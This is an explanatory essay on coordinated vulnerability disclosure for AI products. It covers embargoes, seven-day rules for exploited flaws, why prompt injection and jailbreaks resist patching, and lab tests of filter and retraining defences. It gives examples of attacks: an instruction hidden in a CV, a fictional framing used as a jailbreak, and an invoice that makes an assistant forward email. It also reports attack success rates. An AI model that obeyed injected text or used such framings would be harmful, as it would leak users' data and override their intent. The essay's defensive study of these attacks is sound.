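# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI products, and how vendors and security teams handle live exploits

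## How coordinated disclosure works, and what changes when an exploit is live

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it at an agreed or announced time. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour of software that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. Over that time, coordinated disclosure has spread from desktop software to websites, phones, medical devices and, recently, products built on generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images or actions from an input.

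Coordinated disclosure tries to balance two risks. Publishing a flaw before a remedy exists gives attackers information that users cannot yet act on, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. CERT/CC holds that no general formula resolves this dilemma. It describes disclosure as a process in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

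### The parties

The finder discovers the flaw and usually also reports it. No general rule requires them to, as CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes, so the process depends heavily on their goodwill. Finders generally want a fix within a reasonable time and the freedom to publish their work. Many want credit, and some want a reward. They also have reason to want legal protection, because probing another company's system can fall under anti-hacking laws. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese partners, includes sample wording for a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith.

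The vendor made or maintains the product and wants time to write and test a fix. Deployers are the organisations that use or build on the product and are responsible for their own data and users. They have to install the fix and, until it arrives, decide whether to keep running the product. They need information to make that decision, and Project Zero (2019), a team of vulnerability researchers at Google, reports that defenders ask for more of it.

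A coordinator is an outside body, such as CERT/CC or CISA, that steps in when a vendor does not answer, when the finder has no time to pursue the case, or when one flaw affects many vendors. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency wants the vendor, the finder and itself to publish at the same time, so that users receive clear instructions. If the vendor does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to make contact, with or without a patch.

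One organisation can hold several of these roles. A cloud company that runs its own software for customers is both vendor and deployer, as companies that sell AI assistants over the internet usually are.

### An ordinary case

Suppose a researcher finds that a file-sharing program lets a stranger read other people's files. The researcher looks up the vendor's vulnerability disclosure policy, a public page that explains where to send reports and what testing the vendor permits. The researcher then sends a private report with a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. CISA and its partners advise vendors to acknowledge reports within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to keep them out of the customer support queue, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.

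The vendor's security staff then try to reproduce the flaw. Some reports are too vague to reproduce, and others describe a problem the vendor already knows about. If the report holds up, staff judge how much risk the flaw poses and how soon they must deal with it. They usually give it a severity score, most commonly using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a number from 0 to 10. Silvanovich (2026) points out in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero's statement of its current rules, that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do to users but not whether attackers will discover it.

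Engineers then write a fix, let the researcher check that it works, and search the rest of the code for the same mistake. If the fix will take a long time, the vendor can offer a mitigation, such as a settings change, that blocks or limits an attack without removing the flaw. An organisation authorised to number flaws, often the vendor itself, assigns the vulnerability a CVE, its public identifier. Security scanners use CVEs to match flaws to installed software, and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists CVEs with evidence of real attacks.

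The vendor then publishes an advisory to notify customers. CISA says it should include the affected versions, the root cause, the severity score, the remedy, the CVE, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and what traces an intruder would leave. Some vendors instead include the fix in a routine update without announcing it. CISA and its partners discourage these silent fixes because customers install an update much more slowly when they do not know it fixes a security flaw. Even with an advisory, there is a delay between the release of a fix and its installation, known as the patch gap, during which attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who has not updated.

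### The embargo

The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw keep its details secret. The case for it assumes that only the finder and the vendor know. If so, silence does users little harm and gives the vendor time to prepare a remedy that can be released together with the news. The vendor has no right to an embargo, which CERT/CC calls a courtesy that the finder or coordinator extends and may cut short under their own policies.

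The assumption weakens over time. Someone else may find the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery, and each additional party that knows about it could leak it. CERT/CC therefore recommends that a vendor consider publishing sooner if it receives a second, independent report of an embargoed flaw. It also recommends that finders shorten the embargo when many vendors are involved, even though those cases take the longest to fix.

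Many finders announce a deadline at the outset for the same reason. Project Zero's researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and found that many fixes took over six months and some never came. (Project Zero reserves the name "coordinated disclosure" for that older arrangement; CERT/CC and CISA also use it for disclosure with deadlines.) By July 2025, vendors had met Project Zero's 90-day deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons too, but the contrast with the earlier period is large. Other finders chose different periods. For example, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* provides for publication after 45 days whether or not a patch exists.

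### What a live exploit changes

A live exploit is a working attack that real attackers are using while at least some users are still vulnerable. Once one appears, the assumption behind the embargo has failed. CERT/CC's *Active Exploitation* gives two possible explanations, independent discovery or a leak, and in both cases an adversary is already ahead of the defenders. CERT/CC considers the embargo "effectively moot" then, and advises everyone involved to be ready to end it at once and to publish whatever guidance they have, even without a patch. Even an acknowledgement that the vendor is working on the problem helps deployers adjust.

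Once an exploit is live, secrecy can still keep other attackers from copying it, though it can no longer stop the first attacker. Project Zero describes attackers, including makers of exploit kits (packaged attack tools), who prefer to wait for a published flaw that needs little further work or for someone else's finished exploit to leak. A detailed publication can therefore give many attackers a method that only one group had. But secrecy also harms users who would have switched off the vulnerable feature or searched their systems for an intruder if someone had told them to.

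Whether a notice helps users more than attackers depends a good deal on what it contains. Advice to disable a feature gives users nearly everything they need, and helps a copycat attacker much less than a working demonstration would. Project Zero similarly argued that merely knowing a large component has a flaw doesn't materially help an attacker. That holds as long as turning the hint into an attack takes skilled work, so the argument is weaker for flaws that are easy to reproduce.

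Waiting may also be better in some cases. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a model policy that allows more than a week before disclosure when the delay would do less overall harm, typically because there is evidence that widespread exploitation is unlikely. For example, a single group might be using a flaw against a few chosen targets, and publishing it would warn those targets but expose millions of other users. OpenSSF does not accept a maintainer's wish for more time as a sufficient reason, because each day without a warning adds to the harm.

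### The seven-day rules

Several finders have turned this reasoning into a fixed rule. Google, whose rule is the best known, normally publishes the details of flaws it finds in other vendors' software after 90 days, or sooner if a fix appears. It shortens the period to seven days for a previously unknown, unpatched flaw that attackers are already exploiting, often called a zero-day. Google argues that attackers compromise more devices or accounts each day such a flaw stays undisclosed and unpatched. It concedes that a week may be too short for some vendors to produce an update, but considers it long enough to publish advice on temporarily disabling a service, restricting access or contacting the vendor. If the vendor has released neither a patch nor an advisory after seven days, Google supports researchers who publish the details, so a vendor can meet the deadline with a useful advisory alone.

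Microsoft already opposed all deadlines for fixes when Google introduced its seven-day rule in 2013, according to Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors*. Microsoft argued that a patch has to balance quality against speed. That objection is stronger against requiring a finished patch than against requiring a warning.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar rule for flaws it finds with Claude in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of disclosing an actively exploited flaw within seven days, by which time there should be a patch or mitigation. Anthropic may grant seven more days to a maintainer who asks for them and is actively working on a fix. It normally defers to maintainers on severity, but given credible evidence of exploitation, it applies the seven-day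 target whatever severity they assign. After a patch, it generally withholds full technical details for 30 days, but may publish them sooner if that would materially help defenders against ongoing attacks.

Both companies have recently revised their disclosure timelines without changing their rules for exploited flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its ordinary deadlines to 30 or 45 days starting in January 2027 and leaves the seven-day window unchanged. Silvanovich announced that Project Zero's ordinary deadline will fall in stages from 90 days to 30, while exploited flaws will continue to follow Google's general policy. Project Zero's earlier *90+30 policy* allowed a three-day grace period for exploited flaws and, if the vendor patched in time, a further 30 days before the details were published.

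The security firm VulnCheck normally gives vendors 120 days, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reduces this to seven when the firm determines that attackers are exploiting the flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning to authorities within 24 hours for actively exploited vulnerabilities. In June, *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed this duty as due to start on 11 September 2026.

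Project Zero has sometimes gone past its seven-day deadline for exploited flaws. It lists ten exceptions to its deadlines among 2,103 cases, and four of those exceptions fell under the seven-day rule. One of the four ran to 23 days and the other three to about 100.

The rules also cover only what a finder does with a flaw in somebody else's software. Anthropic's seven-day target does not generally cover reports that outsiders send about Anthropic's own products, which fall under a separate policy. Google, however, writes that it expects others to hold it to the same standard, and that it announces active exploitation of its own products in those products' security bulletins.

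### What an AI product consists of

The model is only one part of an AI product. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the other parts with an assistant that files travel expenses. The model reads the user's photographs of receipts, works out the amounts and categories, and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill, the model may ask permission to look up the company's spending limits and then try again. Anthropic calls this kind of product an agent because the model chooses its own steps, repeatedly acting and observing the result, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions.

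Four things have to work together here. The model is a large file of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input into an output. The material it reads includes standing instructions from the vendor or the employer, such as a rule never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation, as well as receipts, emails, web pages and policy documents. The tools are the services the model can operate, in this case the expense system and perhaps a mailbox and a calendar. Ordinary program code logs the user in, assembles the text for the model, carries out the tool calls and stores the results.

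Different people control these parts. Most AI assistants are hosted, meaning they run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can change them for all users at once. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that vendors of hosted software in general can often get a fix to most customers quickly, whereas fixes to installed software have to wait for each deployer to act. But the deployer often decides which mailboxes and files an assistant may open, and the model may come from a third company that sells it to many others.

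Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, the version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. *FLARE-AI*, the resulting study of how people report flaws in AI systems, gives the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface, or other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

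### Three kinds of flaw

A conventional bug in AI software is in the ordinary code. Suppose an assistant stores each conversation under a number, and its server doesn't check whether the person requesting a conversation is allowed to see it. Anyone who changes the number in the web address can then read a stranger's conversation. This bug doesn't involve the model, and a programmer can fix it by adding the missing check. CERT/CC points out that AI products can have every flaw that other software has, as well as new ones that come from the models and their training data.

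Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads while doing a task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does.

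The article compares this with SQL injection, a conventional bug in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. But a language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. If the assistant can also send email or open files, the attacker may be able to use those tools.

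A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker has forbidden. For example, a user might put a request for help with a biological weapon inside a fictional story and get an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is normally the victim in an indirect prompt injection. The two can overlap. Blue41, at the Belgian university KU Leuven, describes jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve this goal or others, such as phishing or stealing confidential data.

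Where a report goes depends on whether the flaw is a jailbreak or a security vulnerability. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that consistently get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. The form covers only jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats, and people who find security vulnerabilities are directed to a different policy. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know such channels existed, or could not tell which one applied to the flaw they had found.

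## Why a flaw in a generative model does not fit the usual process

On 3 May 2022, the AI security company Preamble privately told OpenAI about a flaw, now called prompt injection, in GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language model. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025), the flaw had no quick fix and still existed months later, when other researchers found it and news of it spread on Twitter.

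Preamble had followed the usual process, but the embargo ended without a patch because others rediscovered the flaw. Preamble sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in presenting such flaws as hard to fix, but later evidence supports it on this point. In 2025, David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre still described no equivalent of the separation between text and commands that prevents SQL injection.

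The usual process rests on five assumptions: the flaw is a distinct defect, the vendor can reproduce it, a fix removes it, it belongs to one vendor, and the affected software has a version number. Conventional bugs in AI products mostly satisfy them. For example, if a missing check lets someone read a stranger's conversation, the defect is in one place in the code, the vendor can reproduce it every time, and adding the check fixes it. Prompt injections and jailbreaks fit these assumptions less well.

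### A distinct defect

In ordinary software, programmers write the code and can correct a faulty line. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that machine-learning models are shaped by data instead, so they rarely contain a simple, localised error to correct. The recruiter's model in the previous section followed an instruction hidden in a CV using the same learned ability it uses to follow the recruiter's instructions, and nobody yet knows how to remove one behaviour while leaving the other intact.

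In *Position*, a paper on the gap between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue that the main kinds of attack work against almost any model, so a report that one more model is vulnerable adds little. They would rather collect reports of the weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

On that view, Preamble had reported a class of attack, which is closer to discovering SQL injection than to finding one web form that allows it. Ordinary disclosure mostly deals with particular cases, and finders can often describe flaws in AI products that way too. For example, a finder might report that when a certain assistant reads a stranger's email, the email can get it to send out the user's files with a certain tool. The vendor may be able to block one of those steps even if the model remains easy to mislead.

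The process does not strictly require a coding error either. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, uses a definition of vulnerability that also covers design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. That definition could include prompt injection, though vendors disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

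The lack of a distinct defect still causes practical problems. If fifty people send fifty differently worded attacks, the vendor has no faulty line of code it can use to determine whether they found one flaw or fifty. It may also be unclear whether a single bad output is a flaw at all. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message has little value. An easy method for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting. To tell the two apart, the vendor needs to know how often the method works.

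### Reproducing the flaw

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that attempts are independent and have the same success rate, *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the vendor's staff try it ten times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. They may then close a true report as impossible to reproduce. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

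The same arithmetic favours an attacker who can try many targets. If an attack succeeds only 2% of the time and the attacker emails it to 200 people's assistants, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and the attacker can expect about four successes. The table gives both sides of the calculation for several success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 10 tests show nothing | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance of at least one success against 200 targets |
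|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 82% | 149 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 598 | 63% |

The problem returns when the vendor tests a fix. Suppose it runs the attack 150 times against the repaired product and never succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 2%, because an attack with that rate would fail 150 times in a row about 5% of the time. This 2% is called the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately three divided by the number of tests. So a fix can pass 150 tests and still leave the attack with a 98% chance of succeeding against at least one of 200 targets. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 tests without a successful attack.

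Real attempts are rarely independent. An attack may work only with certain settings or connected tools, so ten tests on one account tend to succeed or fail together. For the same average success rate, the vendor is then more likely to see no successes than the table indicates. The attacker is also less likely to get at least one success, but when the attack works, it may work on many targets at once. The upper bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker who rewrites the text after each failure may succeed much more often.

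A useful report therefore needs the exact input, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes. Without the number of attempts, the vendor cannot tell a reliable attack from one that worked once in several hundred tries. Cattell and colleagues worry that a finder may draw conclusions from a biased sample, and that a vendor may reject a valid report by claiming that the system is performing within its normal error rate, which outsiders cannot check. They propose an independent panel to examine the vendor's confidential data and settle such disputes.

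Outsiders also struggle to reproduce flaws because the model is often a trade secret. Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the underlying mechanism on a public model instead. In one of their examples, a particular string caused a language model to repeat sensitive training data. If a finder can show why the string works on a public model, other companies can test their own models without seeing the original. This depends on identifying the cause correctly, which the researchers concede may be difficult or impossible.

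### Whether a fix removes the flaw

Lohn and Hoffman wrote in 2022 that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. In one competition to protect image classifiers from subtle changes to pictures, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still worked more than half the time. Protecting against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make a tank appear where there is none.

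Cost can also decide whether a vendor fixes a flaw. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 that it could have addressed by correcting the dataset and retraining the model, but according to Lohn and Hoffman, it did not consider the bug serious enough to justify the estimated $4.6 million cost. The example is less relevant to current products, because a vendor can often adjust a finished model with a shorter round of further training. But further training changes how likely the model is to behave in certain ways without guaranteeing that a particular behaviour has gone, so the effect of such a fix has to be measured.

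A product vendor has options outside the model, and some of them are more dependable. It can block the reported wording, which is quick but may not stop a paraphrase. It can also remove the tool the attack uses, or have ordinary program code require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. With either change, the model may still follow the attacker's text, but it can no longer do that particular damage on its own. Removing the tool doesn't rely on users noticing that something is wrong, as approval does.

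A case from before the current generation of assistants shows this kind of remedy. Proofpoint, an email security company, had a spam-scoring model that returned its exact scores, which attackers could use to build a copy of the model. The flaw received a CVE in 2020. According to Cattell and colleagues, Proofpoint responded by limiting the information its service returned. It only needed to withhold the information that made the model easy to copy, not make copying impossible in principle.

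Vendors can sometimes completely remove a harmful consequence of prompt injection, usually by making the product less useful. The model's tendency to follow injected instructions remains, though, and may matter again when the vendor adds another tool. A new model can also bring back an old flaw. Cattell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the evidence from each accepted report and using it to retest for the flaw automatically and periodically.

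These partial fixes make it hard to decide when an embargo should end. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, records significant discussion of how the "unpatchability" of AI flaws affects a process that keeps flaws secret until a patch exists. If no patch is coming, waiting for one keeps the flaw secret indefinitely. A fixed deadline prevents this, but the finder may then have to publish an attack that still works.

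Lohn and Hoffman recommend organising disclosure around mitigations. Preamble similarly concludes that, for some flaws, people can only apply mitigations and notify the public. A workshop participant suggested telling end users about the inherent vulnerabilities of the systems they use. Bieringer and colleagues instead propose "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that vendors can prepare for each release and use the whole batch to strengthen the next version. Batches seem reasonable for a steady supply of similar jailbreaks, but they would be a poor way to handle a live exploit, because users may need a warning the same day.

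Deployers need to know about such flaws even when no patch is possible, because they can limit what the assistant can reach or decide not to buy it. Lohn and Hoffman cite a British government policy that exempts unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design" software from disclosure, because fixing one vulnerability in it brings no security benefit. That is some reason not to disclose flaws in generative models if the only purpose of disclosure is to get a patch.

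### Who has to act

Suppose a hotel invoice contains hidden text that makes the travel-expense assistant from the previous section forward its user's email to a stranger. The model maker can train the model to resist such text, which would help every product built on it but is probably the slowest remedy. The company that sells the assistant can require approval before it sends email outside the organisation. The employer, as the deployer, can disconnect the mailbox the same day but loses whatever the assistant was doing there.

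If the finder reports only to the model maker, the report goes to the company with the least control over the mailbox. The model maker may reasonably reply that the assistant should never have had unsupervised access to the mailbox, and the seller may just as reasonably reply that the model followed the wrong instructions. Bieringer and colleagues note that people in organisations often assume security is another team's responsibility, and that AI flaws make this easier because they are hard to trace to a cause. The cause might be bad training data, a reused model or faulty code, and it may be impossible to prove which.

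A flaw's severity can also depend on the product. For example, an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green matters much more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. A model maker cannot know every use of its model, so it may underestimate a flaw that is critical to one deployer.

Several models may also share the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who asked them where to report flaws affecting several AI developers. Often they needed to report to several places, each with its own form. One OpenAI form had 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. The study found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw, so if a finder contacts only one company, the others may remain exposed.

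Many conventional programs can contain the same faulty library, and coordinators have long experience of contacting all the vendors involved. The library's maintainer can usually write one fix for everyone to adopt. But companies whose models are all susceptible to prompt injection may each have to find their own partial remedy, and a defence that works in one product may not suit another.

Several proposals would at least get the report to everyone. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a call by 34 authors for better reporting and coordination infrastructure and for protection for researchers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that disclosure centres tag reports and let organisations subscribe to them, so that Meta, for instance, could follow reports about Llama 3.3. FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built after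 their survey, lets a finder write one report and send it to several developers, coordinators and databases.

CERT/CC is one possible recipient of these reports. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, says a coordinator is useful because someone who reports a problem in one model is usually "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" for the same weakness. CERT/CC plans to review reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and issue CVEs and public notes.

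CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of difficulties with internet-connected devices, based on a study in 2014 and 2015. CERT/CC later recognised that many of them also apply to AI systems, so AI researchers do not have to start from nothing. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up coordination.

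Sharing a report more widely also adds people who could leak the flaw. FLARE-AI reduces one risk by not storing reports centrally, but it can't control what happens after a recipient opens one. Deployers are the hardest group to warn safely. They need to be told, because they may be the only ones who know which sensitive files their assistants can open. But a popular assistant may have thousands of deployers, too many to tell in confidence. A warning to all of them is in practice public, which is another reason to keep the attack text out of it.

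Several participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* felt that AI flaws attract more attention than many ordinary ones, which may also discourage vendors from disclosing them or even looking for them. This was an impression that had not been measured, but it suggests that better reporting forms alone will not fix the problem.

### A version number

An ordinary advisory might list versions 4.0 to 4.6 as vulnerable and 4.7 as safe, and deployers can compare those numbers with what they have installed. Users of a hosted assistant often cannot see which version they are using. The vendor may change the model, its standing instructions, a filter or a tool separately, under the same product name. Cattell and colleagues add that some AI systems are retrained continuously, so their behaviour can change from day to day.

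Spring and Householder (2021), both of CERT/CC, conducted a thought experiment in which flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models received CVEs. Identifying every system affected by a flaw in an algorithm would be hard, and the CVE entry could offer only general advice. A CVE for prompt injection in general would have the same weakness, because it would apply to nearly every assistant and give a deployer little information about its own. A CVE for a specific attack path in one product is more useful.

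Flaws in AI products have been handled unevenly. Cattell and colleagues point out that CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, but the flaw did not get a CVE. They also found that CVEs for hosted services exist but are rare.

Customisation also makes version numbers less informative. Lohn and Hoffman observed that many machine-learning systems adapt to individual users, so two people who started with the same model may have different vulnerabilities. Their examples were face recognition on phones and systems that learn a network's normal activity. Differences in connected tools and stored information can have a similar effect in today's assistants, even when the model is identical.

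Bieringer and colleagues recommend giving models and datasets exact identifiers that the person reporting a flaw can see. They also point to AI bills of materials, which list the components of a system so that companies can trace a flaw through their suppliers. For hosted products, dates could partly serve the same purpose. If a vendor states exactly when a flaw was present, deployers know which period of their logs to search, even if the product never had a visible version number.

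### What hosting makes easier, and where that ends

A vendor can fix a hosted product for everyone within hours, without waiting for users to update. With installed software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed, then attack people who have not updated. When the fix is made on the vendor's servers, attackers have no public patch to study, though they can still test the product from outside.

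Hosting also makes it less risky to act quickly. If a new filter blocks legitimate requests, the vendor can undo it almost immediately, so Microsoft's concern about trading patch quality for speed matters less here. The vendor may also be able to search its logs for earlier uses of the attack, depending on what it records. For a conventional bug in a hosted assistant, or a prompt injection that depends on one unnecessary permission, disclosure can work better than it does for installed software, because once the vendor has fixed the problem for everyone, the finder can publish the details with little danger to users.

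Hosting helps the vendor deliver a fix, but that doesn't help much when the fix is incomplete. If the vendor has only taught a filter to recognise the reported text, publishing that text still gives attackers a starting point for variations. Hosting can also make the vendor's work harder to check. Cattell and colleagues note that nobody outside the vendor can reproduce the original problem after the change. The finder may be unable to prove that it existed, and a silent fix can leave customers unaware that they should look for stolen data.

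A vendor controls only the software it hosts. Makers of open-weight models publish the model file for others to download and run. They can release a better version but cannot change the copies people already have or the models built from them. Bieringer and colleagues mention versions of Llama that developers adapted for medical use, whose operators would have to assess and apply any improvement themselves. An attacker can also practise on a private copy without the maker seeing, then try the successful attacks on hosted products, though they may not work there.

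Many hosted assistants also have parts on users' machines, such as browser extensions, plug-ins for code editors and phone apps. A flaw in one of these brings back the patch gap, because attackers can compare the old and new versions as they would with any other installed program. The vendor may be able to make its servers refuse connections from old versions, which protects users but interrupts their work.

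Finally, deployers control many of the settings that determine how much damage an attack can do. These include which mailboxes and files the assistant can access, which outside services it can contact, and sometimes whether it needs approval before acting. The vendor can change the defaults or switch off a feature for everyone in an emergency. Otherwise, it has to explain the risk to deployers and wait for each one to change its settings.

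## Laboratory tests of whether a reported model flaw can be fixed

An attacker can reword a blocked attack, so researchers test a fix by letting a defence learn from some attacks and then trying different ones against it. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal.

### Training a filter on a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a vendor could recover after seeing a few jailbreaks succeed. The researchers studied recovery, rather than trying to build a filter that stops every jailbreak, because people had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of their release.

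The researchers used six published jailbreak strategies against three language models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model was behind a filter, also a language model, that read the user's request and could block it. For each strategy, the researchers gave the defence a few successful examples, sometimes only one. They then tested the defence on two more sets of attacks, each based on 100 harmful requests that did not appear in the examples. One set used the same strategies, and the other used altered versions that, for instance, disguised a request in a different code.

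One example is too little to train a filter, so the researchers used another language model to write variants. That model summarised how the example worked, then wrote a new attack in the same style for a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some attempts did not request anything harmful. One imitation of a request for bomb-making instructions was a question about how to build a device that warns a community of emergencies. The researchers trained the filter on these variants and an equal number of harmless requests.

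With one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on altered ones, averaged across the models. These reductions are relative, so an attack that used to work half the time would now work 0.2% of the time if it was familiar and 3.2% if it was altered. When the filter trained without the generated variants, attacks from the two sets together succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on all of them.

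The researchers also tried a simpler defence, a list of text patterns that matched the observed attacks. It worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on altered ones, as expected of a defence that mostly recognises wording.

The researchers also tested the retrained filter on harmless requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. It refused only slightly more of them than it had before retraining. The test may understate the increase for other harmless requests, because the training used harmless requests from the same collection, and the researchers concede that the filter may partly have learned what that collection looks like.

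The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody rewrote them to beat the retrained filter. The test assumes that a vendor can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which in practice requires monitoring or people willing to report what they find. Even a fast response comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

Vendors now give comparable figures for real products. Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. Its new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers a known attack, so by itself it is a poor guide to how well the filter handles altered versions.

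Filters also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic conceded in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its misuse filters sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different filters. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its stricter filters against hacking interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Those filters guard against a whole category of misuse, so a filter for one reported jailbreak should interfere less.

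### Retraining the model

A filter doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. Google DeepMind tried to change the model, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In the test, which uses invented conversations, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted text. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool correctly and passes the actual private information to the attacker.

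Automated attackers refined their texts on one set of conversations, and the researchers tested the best texts on others. In every setting, at least one of three attack methods worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks they had generated, each paired with a response that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They then replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 test prompts with tools that the training had not covered. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when the automated attackers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best method succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test.

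The training still reduced the average success rate of the three attack methods, from 80% to 33% in the email test and from 98% to 51% in the calendar test. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar one, so the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar tool. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and in the calendar test that method's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

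Defences tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was if they had only replayed the old attacks.

They got a much better result when they also told the model, in a warning placed after the untrusted content, not to expose private information. In the calendar test, the success rate of the strongest attack method fell to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and to 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5 with the warning added.

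The researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability after the retraining, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public ranking of chatbots. The warning is harder to use in a real product, because a user may want the assistant to give a passport number to a hotel. The researchers also suspect that the warning may work less well against attacks with several steps than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

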